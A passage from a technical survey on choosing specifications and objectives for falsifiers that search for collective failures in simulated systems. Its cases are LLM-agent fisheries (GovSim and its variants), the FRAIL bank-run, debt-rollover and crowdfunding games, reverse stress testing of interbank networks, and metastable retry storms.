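The length of the window and the point in the month when the simulator reads the stock both affect which runs this formula counts as failures. Groups that emptied the lake in the first month have a reported survival time of 1, so the measure counts months that began with fish. A group that empties the lake in the twelfth month would still get the full 12. Extending the window to [0, 12] includes the stock after the last harvest, which makes that run a violation. The timing of the reading matters because a harvest that leaves 3 tons violates the rule before regrowth but satisfies it afterwards, when the lake holds 6.

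Here is a group in which each of the five agents tries to take 12 tons every month:

| Month | Stock at start | Total catch | Stock after regrowth | Margin above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 80 | 75 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 35 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | −5 |

The robustness of the run is its smallest margin, −5, and its survival time is 3. The margins fall steadily within the run, but a falsifier compares the scores of whole runs, which are much less useful for guiding the search. If a group takes a steady total of 50 tons or less each month, the lake is full at the start of every month and the score is 95. If it takes 51 tons, the stock goes 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, 38, 0, and the score is −5. One extra ton a month lowers the score by 100 points, and the scores for smaller catches don't show that the drop is near. The length of the simulation matters too, because a tester who stopped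 the 51-ton run after three months would see 86 tons in the lake.

### Over-usage as an early warning

The catch itself gives the search more to go on. A tester can write

always[0, 11] (total catch ≤ stock ÷ 2),

which compares the group's catch with the sustainability threshold. Steady totals of 30, 45 and 51 tons now score 20, 5 and −19, so the falsifier can tell that 45 is closer to trouble than 30. (At 51 tons the margin is only −1 in the first month, but it reaches −19 when the agents take the last 38 tons.) In the example above, the first month already has a margin of 50 − 60 = −10, two months before the lake is empty.

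GovSim's over-usage measure expresses the same idea, but the published formula compares each agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group. The 12-ton catches never exceed the group thresholds of 50, 40 and 20 tons, so over-usage is zero in a run that ends in collapse. The figures in Curvo and colleagues' reproduction do not fit this formula. Their GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each from a full lake and had an over-usage of 100%, which makes sense only if the limit was one agent's share, 10 tons.

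*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studies agents that write their own fishing laws. It replaced the earlier measure because it almost never registered anything in runs with newer models. The new measure, *overshoot*, is the share of months in which the group's total catch exceeds half the lake's capacity. It flags the first two months of the example, when the catch is 60 tons a month. It misses the third, when the agents take the last 40 tons, because 40 is less than half the capacity of 100. Comparing the total catch with half the current stock would flag all three.

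An early indicator is useful as an objective only if it tends to come before the failure. Curvo and colleagues report that groups typically collapsed within two months when their first harvest took more than 70% of the fish in the lake, while groups that took less than 50% lasted the full year. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because each group consisted of copies of one model and each model had only a few runs. The size of the first harvest may therefore reflect little more than which model is playing.

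Their mixed groups show that a bad first month need not lead to collapse. In one run, four DeepSeek-V3 agents took 10 tons each and a GPT-4o-mini agent took 20, for the same total of 60 tons as in the worked example. In the discussion afterward, the others proposed a limit of 10 tons, and the GPT-4o-mini agent reduced its catch. Every run with this mix lasted twelve months. Rehm found something similar with Qwen 3.5 122B. When its groups could make laws and fish were plentiful, they overshot in 35% of months but survived in all five runs without anyone starving.

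Failures can also begin after the first month. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a pattern for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to make money and ignore the lake's future. Across the three versions of the game, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. An objective based only on the first month's catch could not detect this disturbance, and a falsifier that used it would learn to provoke greedy openings.

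The indicator is therefore better for choosing the next disturbance than for deciding whether a run has failed. A tester can calculate it every month but count a run as a failure only if the run violates the stock formula. The indicator can also save a lot of computing time. According to Piatti and colleagues, a full run with an open-weight model takes about four hours, and a run that fails in the first month takes half an hour. A falsifier could try many disturbances for one month each and continue only the runs with the largest excess catch, while still completing some runs that began well.

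### What a total hides

Neither the stock nor the total catch depends on who gets the fish. Five agents that take 10 tons each remove 50 tons from a full lake, and so do five agents that take 42, 2, 2, 2 and 2 tons. In both cases, the lake recovers to 100 tons, the stock formula gives a score of 95, and the group's efficiency is 100%.

The Gini coefficient distinguishes the two groups. It is 0 for the first because all the catches are equal. In the second, the large catch differs from each of the four small ones by 40 tons. Counting each pair in both directions gives D = 2 · 4 · 40 = 320, and dividing by 2 · 5 · 50 = 500 gives 0.64. GovSim's equality measure is therefore 1 for the first group and 0.36 for the second.

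Equality can also be a misleading measure. The GPT-4o-mini groups that emptied the lake in a month scored 100% because each agent had taken the same amount. The measure also uses each agent's total over the whole run, so a group whose members take turns at the large catch can look equal at the end even if the others had very little in the meantime. The Gini coefficient for five agents cannot exceed 0.8, even if one agent takes everything. This maximum rises with the number of agents, so a threshold chosen for five agents may not suit fifty.

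If agents need a minimum catch to continue, a tester can specify that minimum directly. The requirement "The smallest catch is always at least 7 tons" scores 3 for the equal group and −5 for the unequal one. A group in which everyone takes 5 tons would also fail this requirement, although the equality measure would rate that group as perfect.

### What has to survive

Rehm's version of the fishery has such a minimum. Each agent needs 7 tons a month, and any shortfall comes out of its savings. An agent whose savings cannot cover the shortfall leaves the game for good. Rehm calls this retirement, though it amounts to starvation. In some runs, the agents could propose laws, written as short Python programs, and vote on them. A law could limit catches, move resources between agents or expel a member.

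Survival can therefore be defined in more than one way. Rehm's looser measure requires the run to last twelve months with at least one agent still present. The stricter measure, *intact-community survival*, requires twelve months in which nobody starves. A formula about the fish stock alone is looser than both, because if every agent starved, the lake would refill and the run would get the highest possible score.

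The difference is clear in groups of Mistral Large 3 that fished without laws. The lake could supply 50 tons a month and the five agents needed 35. All five runs lasted twelve months without overshoot in any month, but on average only 1.6 agents were left at the end. A search based on the stock or on overshoot would have classed these runs as safe.

Rehm tested eight models, with five runs each, under three levels of supply. When fish were plentiful, letting agents make laws raised intact-community survival from 52.5% to 75.0%. The evidence for this gain is moderate, with a p-value of 0.035 before correcting for the study's six comparisons and 0.211 after. In the harshest setting, the lake's capacity fell to 56 tons, so it could supply only 28 tons a month. Intact-community survival was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. Harvests alone could not feed all five agents, so a tester would have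 to decide whether to count starvation there against the agents. The same problem is more acute in simulated car crashes.

Two changes to the harsh setting each raised intact-community survival to 27.5%. One let the agents reason at length before they proposed laws and voted. The other gave the group a shared reserve of 100 tons, which the agents could distribute by law. The two results match only because intact-community survival does not count expulsion as a loss. The table gives the share of the 40 runs in each condition that met each of three requirements. The last row follows from Rehm's account of the successful runs.

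| Requirement after twelve months | Laws only | Laws and extended reasoning | Laws and a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one agent remains | 25.0% | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Nobody has starved | 2.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| All five agents remain | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |

With extended reasoning, all eleven successful groups had reduced their membership. With the reserve, ten of the eleven had kept everyone. The only success with laws alone came from a group that voted to expel four of its five members. That run could be a success or close to the worst outcome, depending on what the fishery is for. Losing four agents may be acceptable if they are interchangeable programs that one company runs to do a job, but if each agent acts for a different owner, four owners have lost their access to the resource.

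A tester who wants all five agents to survive could require "members = 5" at every step, but this count does not change until the first agent leaves. The lowest value of catch plus savings across the agents guides the search earlier, because it falls towards 7 before anyone starves. Joining a requirement on this value to the stock formula with "and" causes the scale problem again, even though both are in tons. If each agent takes 10 tons and has no savings, the food margin is 3 and the stock margin is 95, so separate searches are again safer.

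### One score from five measures

A weighted average is an obvious way to turn several measures into one objective. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use one to study how groups behave when their instructions describe the agents as friendly or hostile to one another. Their score S rescales each of five GovSim measures so that higher is better, then combines them:

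S = (2/8) survival time + (2/8) survival rate + (2/8) absence of over-usage + (1/8) total gain + (1/8) equality

They give the larger weights to the three measures they consider direct signs of sustainability. Efficiency is not in the formula, but average total gain divided by its maximum of 120 tons gives much the same information. Normalised welfare, which is more common in models of markets, is also based on this kind of rescaling.

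The table uses invented groups to show the effect of the weights. It gives S out of 100, assuming that every run of a group goes the same way. One column measures over-usage against the published threshold for the whole group, and the other against an equal share for each agent.

| Group | S with the group threshold | S with a per-agent share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tons each for twelve months | 100 | 100 |
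| 42, 2, 2, 2 and 2 tons for twelve months | 92 | 87 |
| 1 ton each for twelve months | 89 | 89 |
| 20 tons each, lake empty after one month | 42 | 17 |

The very unequal group loses only 8 points in the first column. The Gini coefficient for five agents cannot exceed 0.8 and equality has a weight of 1/8, so the equality term can lower a group's score by at most 10 points. Wasting nine-tenths of the possible catch lowers it by 11. Both reductions are small compared with the 50 points that depend on survival time and survival rate, which measure nearly the same thing.

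A falsifier that minimises S with the group threshold would rank the timid group as worse than the unequal one. Swapping the weights of equality and survival rate reverses the ranking, because the unequal group falls to 84 while the timid group stays at 89. Changing the definition of over-usage also reverses it, as the second column shows. The agents behave identically in each case, so only the weights and definitions determine which group the search would pursue.

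The last row also shows that a group can destroy its resource in the first month and still score 42, mostly because the published over-usage formula detects no over-usage and all the agents took equal amounts. As with other aggregate metrics, the tester still needs a formula to identify a collapse.

Shen and colleagues' results show how much a falsifier could achieve by changing only the agents' instructions. In groups of three GPT-4.1 agents, S was about 81 points higher when the instructions described all relations between the agents as positive rather than negative. No measure contributes more than 25 points, so at least four of the five must have improved. For Qwen-3-32B, descriptions of how favourably the agents regarded one another made a difference of 24.7 points (95% interval −13.7 to 63.4). A change of that size could mean that nearly all the groups went from collapse to survival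 in their final months, or that several measures improved a little. A tester who searches with a weighted score should record its parts for every run, because the total does not show which kind of failure the search has found.

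## Market freezes: bank runs and missing funding

Agents in the fishery fail by taking too much, but agents in a financial system can also fail by holding back, as when lenders stop renewing loans or investors wait for one another until it is too late to fund a worthwhile project. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulates both kinds of failure. Its simulator, FRAIL, has language-model agents play three games: a bank run, a debt rollover and a crowdfunding campaign.

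### Three games about money

The bank in the first game has 15 depositors with 15 units of deposits in total. In each of twelve rounds, every depositor decides whether to withdraw or stay. The bank has 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets, which pay 1.131 each at the end of the game but only 0.85 if the bank sells them early. It pays withdrawals from cash first and then by selling assets, up to 3.75 units per round. The bank fails if it cannot pay a withdrawal (a *liquidity failure*) or if, at the end of a round, its cash plus the final value of its assets is less than it has promised the remaining depositors (*insolvency*).

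A depositor who withdraws gets 1 per unit, and one who stays until the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives, so everyone is better off if everyone stays. But if the bank fails after 9 units have been withdrawn, the holders of the other 6 share what the remaining assets sell for, about 0.82 per unit. A depositor who puts the chance of such a failure above roughly 40% does better, on average, by withdrawing.

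The second game has a borrower and eight creditors, each owed one unit. The borrower's assets, worth 9.5 units in total, pay out in rounds 4 to 7, but the loans fall due in pairs in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A creditor whose loan is due can demand repayment or renew the loan for a round at 2% interest. To raise cash before its assets pay out, the borrower has to sell them at 70% of their value. It defaults under the same two conditions as the bank. If both creditors in the first pair demand repayment, the borrower becomes insolvent. It must pay 2.04 units but has only 0.2 in cash, so it sells 2.63 units of assets to cover the rest. That leaves 6.87 units of assets against the 6.89 it will eventually owe the other six creditors.

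In the third game, 15 investors can each pledge one unit to a project. Once the pool holds 14 units, the founder may launch, and each backer receives 1.15 units one round after the launch. If the founder hasn't launched by the end of round 9, the campaign fails and the backers get their money back. Unpledged money earns 3% interest per round, while pledged money earns nothing until the launch, so each investor wants the others to pledge first.

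Fu and colleagues record two outcomes for each run. The *success indicator* is 1 if the bank survives, the borrower meets all its debts or the project launches in time, and 0 otherwise. The other is *normalised welfare*:

W̃ = (W − W_worst) ÷ (W_best − W_worst)

Here W is total welfare, which includes the payoff of the bank, borrower or founder. W_worst and W_best are the lowest and highest totals that Fu and colleagues derive from the game's settings.

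### How often the agents failed

The experiment used seven models that were available in September 2026, among them GPT-5.6 in two versions, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. All agents in a run were copies of one model. In the baseline, they could not communicate and saw only their own position and the public figures from the previous round. Three variants let them make commitments that the simulator enforced:

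- With *paid commitments*, the bank, borrower or founder offers participants money for a promise to stay or to pledge.
- With *central agreements*, the same party asks for commitments without paying for them, and a signer can leave after one round's notice.
- With *participant-led coalitions*, the depositors, creditors or investors organise themselves. Members lock in their money, see how much the group has committed, and can vote to announce the total to outsiders.

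Each model played each game five times under each of the four conditions. The table gives average normalised welfare, with the share of successful runs in brackets.

| Game | Baseline | Paid commitments | Central agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 0.215 (23%) | 0.507 (54%) | 0.615 (71%) | 0.737 (74%) |
| Debt rollover | 0.168 (17%) | 0.514 (51%) | 0.627 (63%) | 0.555 (57%) |
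| Crowdfunding | 0.792 (77%) | 0.819 (97%) | 0.876 (86%) | 0.921 (86%) |

In the baseline, 77% of the banks failed, 83% of the borrowers defaulted and 23% of the projects never launched. Success in one game did not reliably predict success in another. DeepSeek's agents, for example, kept the bank open in all five runs of one game but let the borrower default in all five runs of another. With so few runs, the results for individual models are imprecise. A model that failed all five runs could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, the upper end of the 95% interval.

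The failure rates also depend on how Fu and colleagues designed the games. They set the parameters so that each game ends well if the agents coordinate and can easily end badly if they don't. They also reminded depositors in the instructions that heavy withdrawals may signal higher risk, which could have encouraged some to withdraw.

Coalitions cut withdrawals from 54% of deposits to 18%, although the bank still failed in all five runs with one version of GPT-5.6. Early commitment seems to matter most. Across the experiment, 82% of runs succeeded when agents had committed more than 45% of the funds at some point in the first three rounds, compared with 37% when they had committed no more than 10%. However, news of commitments could arrive within the same round in the variants, giving agents fresher information than in the baseline, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the promise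 from the effect of the news.

### The indicator and welfare as objectives

A falsifier could minimise either measure. The published settings are enough to work out what it would find in the bank-run game. The last column below gives a third measure, the *solvency margin*, which is the bank's cash plus the final value of its assets, minus what it has promised the remaining depositors.

| Units withdrawn | Success indicator | Normalised welfare | Solvency margin |
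|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | −0.55 |

The indicator stays at 1 until the bank fails, so it gives a search no more guidance than the constant score did for cars. Welfare falls gradually, because each early sale destroys some of the assets' value, and it can fall a long way without a failure. In one simulation with GPT-5.6 agents under a central agreement, the bank survived with a welfare of about 0.45, close to 0.43, the lowest score a surviving bank can have. A tester who set the failure threshold at 0.5 would have counted that bank as failed.

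Welfare is always zero once the bank fails, because a failed bank ends up selling all its assets at 0.85. Welfare therefore doesn't distinguish a narrow failure from a severe one. The solvency margin can distinguish them, and its sign matches the verdict. This margin is the robustness of a formula that requires the bank to be solvent at the end of every round.

That formula leaves out liquidity failures, but they cannot occur with these settings. The bank becomes insolvent after 8.48 units of withdrawals but could raise 13.9 units by selling everything. At most 3.75 units can leave per round, so the insolvency check always stops the game before withdrawals reach 13.9 units. A falsifier set to find only liquidity failures would use its whole budget without finding one.

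Agents in FRAIL report a probability of withdrawing, and the simulator draws the actual decision at random. These reports offer an even earlier signal than the balance sheet. The average reported probability rose towards 53% in the baseline, but when there was a coalition, the average among depositors outside it stayed near 20%. A falsifier could use this average to tell a nervous group from a calm one before anyone withdraws.

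For the bank, welfare and the indicator rarely pull apart, but in the crowdfunding game they can rank outcomes in opposite orders. With Claude Sonnet 5, no project launched in the baseline, and all five launched with paid commitments. Average welfare nevertheless fell from 0.630 to 0.588. The reason is the interest that investors give up while their money sits in the pool, as four invented campaigns show:

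| Campaign | Success indicator | Total payoff | Normalised welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pledges in round 1, launch in round 1 | 1 | 22.80 | 1.00 |
| Nobody ever pledges | 0 | 20.16 | 0.64 |
| Everyone pledges in round 1, launch in round 9 | 1 | 18.00 | 0.35 |
| Everyone pledges in round 1, no launch | 0 | 15.45 | 0 |

A falsifier that minimised welfare would move away from campaigns that nobody joins, the clearest case of missing funding, and towards those with a full pool and a founder who hesitates. The choice of measure also affects which remedy looks best. Of the three variants, paid commitments produced the most launches but the lowest welfare.

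The conflict between welfare and launches grew when Fu and colleagues made the game harder by requiring all 15 pledges, lowering the reward and raising the interest on unpledged money to 4%. Claude Sonnet 5 agents then averaged a welfare of 0.818 over five campaigns with no launches. With central agreements, Qwen's agents went from no launches to five, but their welfare slipped from 0.664 to 0.657. Either measure can be right, depending on the project. If the project matters only for the money it earns, a late launch may be worse than none. If it is a vaccine or a bridge, the payoffs leave out most of its value, so the tester should measure launches instead.

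### Failures in which nothing happens

The specifications for fish stocks and solvent banks use "always", and a run violates them at the moment when something goes wrong. A freeze has no such moment, because it consists of an event that does not occur. Its specification says "eventually":

eventually[1, 9] (pledges ≥ 14).

The robustness score is the highest number of pledges in the window minus 14. If pledges peak at 12, the score is −2, even if backers later withdraw and the pool shrinks to 5. A campaign that peaks at 3 scores −11, so the score distinguishes a near miss from a campaign that attracted few pledges.

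The score hardly distinguishes between campaigns that reach the goal. With only 15 investors, every such run scores 0 or 1, whether the pool fills in round 1 or round 9. A falsifier that starts from successful runs therefore gets almost no information about which came closer to a freeze. Akazaki and Hasuo's averaged "eventually" would help, since it gives lower scores to runs that reach the goal late. A simpler option is to maximise the round in which the project launches.

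Even when the pool is full, the founder still has to decide to launch. If the pool reaches 14 and the founder waits too long, the run satisfies the formula but the project fails. The tester can use the pool to guide the search, then judge the result by whether the project launched.

Searching for freezes is slow because a campaign without a launch has to run until the deadline before it counts as a failure. A failed fishing run, by comparison, ends as soon as the lake is empty.

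Whether a run counts as a freeze depends on the deadline. Suppose the pool holds 6, 9, 11, 12, 13 and 14 units at the end of the first six rounds. With a deadline after round 4, the peak is 12 and the score is −2; with a deadline after round 5, the score is −1. With any later deadline, the same behaviour satisfies the formula. In FRAIL, projects that launched did so in round 3.4 on average in the baseline and in round 1.3 with coalitions. A two-round deadline would therefore probably make coalitions look even better relative to the baseline.

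FRAIL's investors know how many rounds remain, so shortening the deadline in the game can change what the agents do. A tester who wants to know whether a tighter deadline causes freezes has to run the simulation again, because shortening the window in the formula only rescores existing runs.

Many markets have no deadline to borrow. A credit market should keep producing loans indefinitely, which calls for a nested formula such as

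always[0, 90] eventually[0, 10] (new loans ≥ 1),

where each step is a day. Any eleven consecutive days must include at least one new loan. With a window of two days, a long weekend would count as a freeze, and with a window of 60, firms could go bankrupt for lack of credit before the formula registered anything. A defensible choice depends on how long the participants can manage without the event, for example on how many days of wages a typical borrower holds in cash.

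### From measuring failures to solving for the shock

FRAIL measures how often agents fail under settings chosen in advance. It does not search for the settings that make them fail. The bank's arithmetic does allow a small search by hand, for the smallest amount of withdrawals that makes the bank insolvent. Fu and colleagues ran four of their models under easier and harder settings as well as the standard ones, which gives the following comparison for the baseline:

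| Settings | Withdrawals that make the bank insolvent | Banks that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 11.5 of 15 units | 3 of 20 |
| Standard | 8.5 of 15 units | 1 of 20 |
| Harder | 3.7 of 15 units | 0 of 20 |

In *reverse stress testing*, an analyst starts with a failure or loss and looks for the smallest scenario that would produce it. In an ordinary stress test, a regulator instead chooses a scenario, such as a recession, and calculates the losses. Regulators in Britain and the European Union already required individual banks to run reverse stress tests when *Reverse stress testing interbank networks* (Grigat and Caccioli, 2017) applied the idea to a whole network of banks.

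They took their model of how losses spread from *Leveraging the network* (Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2016). In that model, a bank passes on losses even if it does not default. When its equity (what it owns minus what it owes) shrinks, it becomes less certain to repay its debts, so those debts are worth less to the banks that lent to it. Battiston and colleagues cite an estimate by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, that about two-thirds of the losses attributed to counterparty risk in the 2007–2008 crisis came from such revaluations and a third from actual defaults.

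The equation for bank i is

hᵢ(t) = β Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + uᵢ(t).

Here hᵢ(t) is the share of bank i's original equity lost by step t. Λᵢⱼ is the amount bank i has lent to bank j, divided by bank i's equity, and β sets how strongly a borrower's loss reduces the value of its debt. The shock uᵢ(t) is bank i's loss on assets outside the network by step t, again as a share of its equity.

In an example with two banks and β = 1, each has lent the other an amount equal to half its own equity. Bank A loses 10% of its equity on outside assets in step 1, and those assets do not recover. In step 2, bank B writes down its loan to A and loses 5%. In step 3, A writes down its loan to B, bringing its total loss to 12.5%. The losses settle at 13.3% for A and 6.7% for B, which together are twice the original shock.

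Grigat and Caccioli then look for the smallest shocks that leave every bank with a loss of at least ℓᵢ at the final step T:

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σₜ (uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(t − 1))²
subject to hᵢ(T) ≥ ℓᵢ for every bank i.

Squaring the shocks affects which scenario counts as "smallest". A bank that loses 8% in one step adds four times as much to the sum as one that loses 2% in each of four steps, so the solution favours gradual shocks spread over many banks. A tester who measured size by the number of banks hit, or by the largest single shock, would get a different scenario for the same loss. In an agent ecosystem, the tester must also decide whether one long outage is a bigger disturbance than ten short ones.

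The constraint is also narrower than "a large systemic loss" because it requires every bank to reach its own loss threshold. If 43 banks lost all their equity and the last one lost 9%, the scenario would not meet a 10% threshold. Losses that banks recover before step T do not count either.

### What the reverse test found

The data cover the 44 banks in a European stock index in 2015. Grigat and Caccioli had each bank's equity and its total lending to and borrowing from other banks, but not who had lent to whom. They filled in the missing loans with a standard algorithm, which produced a network where every bank lends to every other, although real networks have far fewer links.

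The results depend mainly on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix βΛ, called λ here. It is roughly the factor by which losses grow each time the banks pass them on, and it was 0.5 in the two-bank example. As λ rises, smaller shocks suffice to produce the same final loss. If all banks have the same λ and the same target loss ℓ, the minimum value of the sum of squares has a formula:

K = ℓ² ÷ Σₛ (1 + λ + … + λ^(T−s))², with s running from 1 to T.

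Over 20 steps, raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 makes K about a million times smaller, so the shocks are about a thousand times smaller. When λ is above 1, a long enough run needs almost no shock. The search then reveals more about the network's instability than about which scenarios are dangerous.

Among the 44 real banks, the shocks also became concentrated in fewer banks as λ rose. For λ = 1.5, Grigat and Caccioli's text attributes roughly 70% of the final losses to shocks at five banks, but the caption of the corresponding chart attributes 50% to shocks at ten. By either figure, shocks at a few banks account for much of the losses, and shocks to randomly chosen banks showed no such concentration. The ranking of banks by shock size was fairly stable. After random changes of up to 10% in the banks' equity, a bank moved 0.8 places on average and six at most.

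Grigat and Caccioli used this ranking to distribute extra capital equal to 5% of the system's total. When λ was above 1, giving more to the banks with the largest shocks reduced losses by more than raising every bank's equity by 5%. But they tested both policies against the scenario that produced the ranking, so the result does not show that the targeted policy would protect the system from other shocks.

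Their banks are also passive. They don't sell assets, call in loans or refuse new ones when conditions worsen. FRAIL shows how much leaving out reactions can hide. Under the easier settings, the bank could survive losing three-quarters of its deposits, so it would pass a test of its balance sheet alone. Seventeen of 20 banks still failed, because the depositors reacted to one another's withdrawals. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Ruaño and Rajan, 2026) studies how such withdrawals spread between language-model depositors.

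When agents react, there is no equation to solve, but the idea still works with a simulator. The falsifier first finds any disturbance that causes the failure, then reduces it step by step as long as the failure persists. Because results vary between runs, the tester must also set how often the failure has to recur, for example in eight of ten runs.

### Likely shocks, many shocks and the whole curve

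The smallest shock is not necessarily a likely one. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, instead look for the most probable scenario that pushes a single bank's capital ratio below a threshold. The *capital ratio* is the bank's core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. They also collect scenarios that are nearly as probable, which may involve very different events. The method requires a probability distribution for the shocks, which banks can estimate from decades of market data, but nobody has comparable records for ecosystems of AI agents.

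The threshold is an example of a specification that drifted from its source. It was meant to match a European Central Bank (ECB) test that asked banks for scenarios that would lower their capital ratio by at least three percentage points. The formula instead multiplies the starting ratio by 0.97, which lowers it by only 3%. For a bank with a ratio of 15%, the ECB's target is 12% and the formula's is 14.55%, which a far milder scenario would reach.

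*Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (ECB Banking Supervision) reports the results of the ECB's 2026 test, in which 110 banks received the same target loss and designed their own scenarios. About a quarter of the banks included a conflict in the Middle East, such as a closure of the Strait of Hormuz. According to *Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026), some banks focused mainly on tariffs. Banks given a fixed loss could thus still overlook threats, and an automated search could avoid this only if its disturbances included those threats.

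Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. ECB Banking Supervision notes that such a bank could be safe, or its model could respond too weakly to shocks. The same doubt applies to a falsifier that finds only extreme disturbances. Many banks also planned similar rescue measures, which may work less well if the banks all use them at once. No bank could detect this problem from its own test, because each had specified a loss only for itself and no one had specified a loss for the whole system.

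The total loss across a system may not show who bears it, as with total welfare in the fishery. For scenarios that exceed a loss threshold, Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, therefore also records the share of institutions that suffer a loss and how concentrated the total loss is. The method produces many scenarios, whereas Grigat and Caccioli's produces one. It takes ordinary samples of the risk factors and stretches them, the largest factors most, so that more samples cross the threshold in the ways most likely to cause a large loss. In a simulated reinsurance network, Deo set the threshold at a loss that one ordinary scenario in a thousand exceeds. A standard generator produced no such scenario in 100,000 attempts, while Deo's method closely reproduced the distribution of severe losses from 1,000 samples or fewer.

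Calafiore, Della Rossa and Proskurnikov (2026), in *Worst-Case Contagion in Financial Networks*, reverse the problem again by fixing the largest allowed change in asset prices, ε, and maximising the total unpaid debt between banks. Repeating this for every ε gives a curve of the worst possible loss. The curve stays at zero as long as every bank can pay in full, then rises in increasingly steep straight segments. It may jump once ε is large enough that a bank's obligations outside the network can exceed everything it has.

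Searching for a single preset loss can miss such a jump. Suppose the worst loss goes straight from 40 to 70 at some shock size ε. A reverse stress test for a loss of 41 then gives the same shock size as one for a loss of 70. A tester who ran only the first test would learn ε, but not that a shock of that size can cause a loss of 70 while a slightly smaller one causes at most 40. Running the search for several losses, or for several shock sizes, would reveal the jump.

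Some freezes cause no one to lose money. In the crowdfunding game, a failed campaign returns every pledge in full, and money that was never pledged earns interest throughout. Investors who ignore the project begin with 15 units and end with 20.16, so a search for scenarios in which they lose money would miss the freeze. They are worse off only relative to the 21.85 units they would have had after an immediate launch. To find this kind of failure, the tester has to either set a forgone gain in advance or use the formula to specify the launch that should have happened.

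## Runaway loops: retry storms that outlast their cause

Unlike in a frozen market, participants in a runaway loop stay busy, but they get almost nothing useful done, and they carry on after the event that started the trouble has passed. Engineers call this a *metastable failure*, in which a brief trigger pushes a system into a bad state and the system's own reactions keep it there. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the idea. The best-known example is the retry storm.

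### How a retry storm sustains itself

Suppose a server can handle 300 requests per second and normally receives 280. It answers them in order of arrival. If a client gets no answer within one second, it resends the request once, and the first copy stays in the queue.

Now demand briefly rises to 400 requests per second, so the queue grows by 100 every second. If the spike lasts two seconds, it leaves 200 requests waiting. A new request then waits two-thirds of a second, nobody times out, and the queue disappears within ten seconds. If the spike lasts four seconds, the queue reaches 400 and a new request waits 1.3 seconds, so clients time out and start sending everything twice. Demand has returned to 280, but the server now receives 560 requests per second, so the queue keeps growing and later clients time out as well.

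The storm continues after the spike ends. To stop it, operators have to cut demand below 150, because the requests and their retries together stay under 300 only below that level. A server with demand below 150 recovers from any spike, while one with demand between 150 and 300 works well until something triggers a storm. Bronson and colleagues call these two conditions *stable* and *vulnerable*.

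Operators accept the vulnerable condition because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that handles 300 requests per second behind a cache that answers 90% of requests. Together they can serve 3,000 requests per second, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database.

### Metastable failures in cloud outages

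Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the failures studied. Others persisted because of resource-intensive error handling, programs competing for the same locks or, at Twitter, the process that frees unused memory. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common, and the longest lasted just over three days. In more than 55% of cases, engineers had to turn work away to end the failure.

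These figures don't measure the share of all outages that are metastable. Huang and colleagues looked for signs of a self-sustaining effect in public reports, which cover only failures serious enough to warrant one, and they often had to judge from thin descriptions. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, by employees of a large cloud provider, describes such failures as rare and says ordinary safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of failures.

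The survey is more useful as a guide to what a falsifier should vary. Engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration change, triggered about 45% of the failures, and load spikes triggered about 35%. About 45% of the failures had more than one trigger. Many triggers reduced capacity without changing demand, so a falsifier that varied only demand would miss them. In the example above, cutting capacity to 200 for four seconds would start the same storm as the spike.

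### Busy servers and useful work

*Throughput* counts all the requests that the server completes. *Goodput* counts only those that are still useful, which here means that the answer arrives before the client stops waiting. The two are equal in normal operation and move in opposite directions during a storm:

| Requests per second | New requests | Retries | Throughput | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
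| Normal operation | 280 | 0 | 280 | 280 |
| Retry storm | 280 | 280 | 300 | 0 |

A search that minimised throughput would move away from the failure, because the server completes more requests during the storm than before it. The number of incoming messages is also a poor measure of health, because it doubles during the storm and could be mistaken on a dashboard for growing popularity.

Goodput is the right quantity to measure, but "goodput is always at least 250" is a poor specification. It counts every short dip as a failure, including dips from which the server recovers in seconds. It also lets the falsifier succeed without finding a retry loop. If 10,000 requests arrive within one second, 9,700 are left in the queue, and answers are late until the queue has shrunk to 300. With 20 requests per second of spare capacity, this takes 470 seconds even if no client ever retries. Goodput falls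 to zero, the score falls to its minimum of −250, and the falsifier stops searching.

### A specification for recovery

A better formula leaves the spike out and judges what follows. Requiring goodput to return within a time T after the trigger ends gives

eventually[0, T] (goodput ≥ g).

A single good reading satisfies this, even if goodput collapses again a moment later. The level therefore has to hold for a further time W:

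eventually[0, T] always[0, W] (goodput ≥ g).

Finally, the requirement should apply after every trigger in the run:

always (trigger ends → eventually[0, T] always[0, W] (goodput ≥ g)).

"Trigger ends" should be true only if conditions then stay normal for at least T + W. Otherwise, the formula would count a failure to recover from one spike even when the falsifier had already sent another.

The arrow means "if, then", which normally brings in the scale problem. A falsifier can avoid that problem here because it creates the trigger, so the step where the trigger ends is known, and the falsifier can score the part after the arrow from that step only.

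The next table compares the three versions on four invented runs, with one reading per minute from the end of the trigger, g = 250, T = 3 and W = 2:

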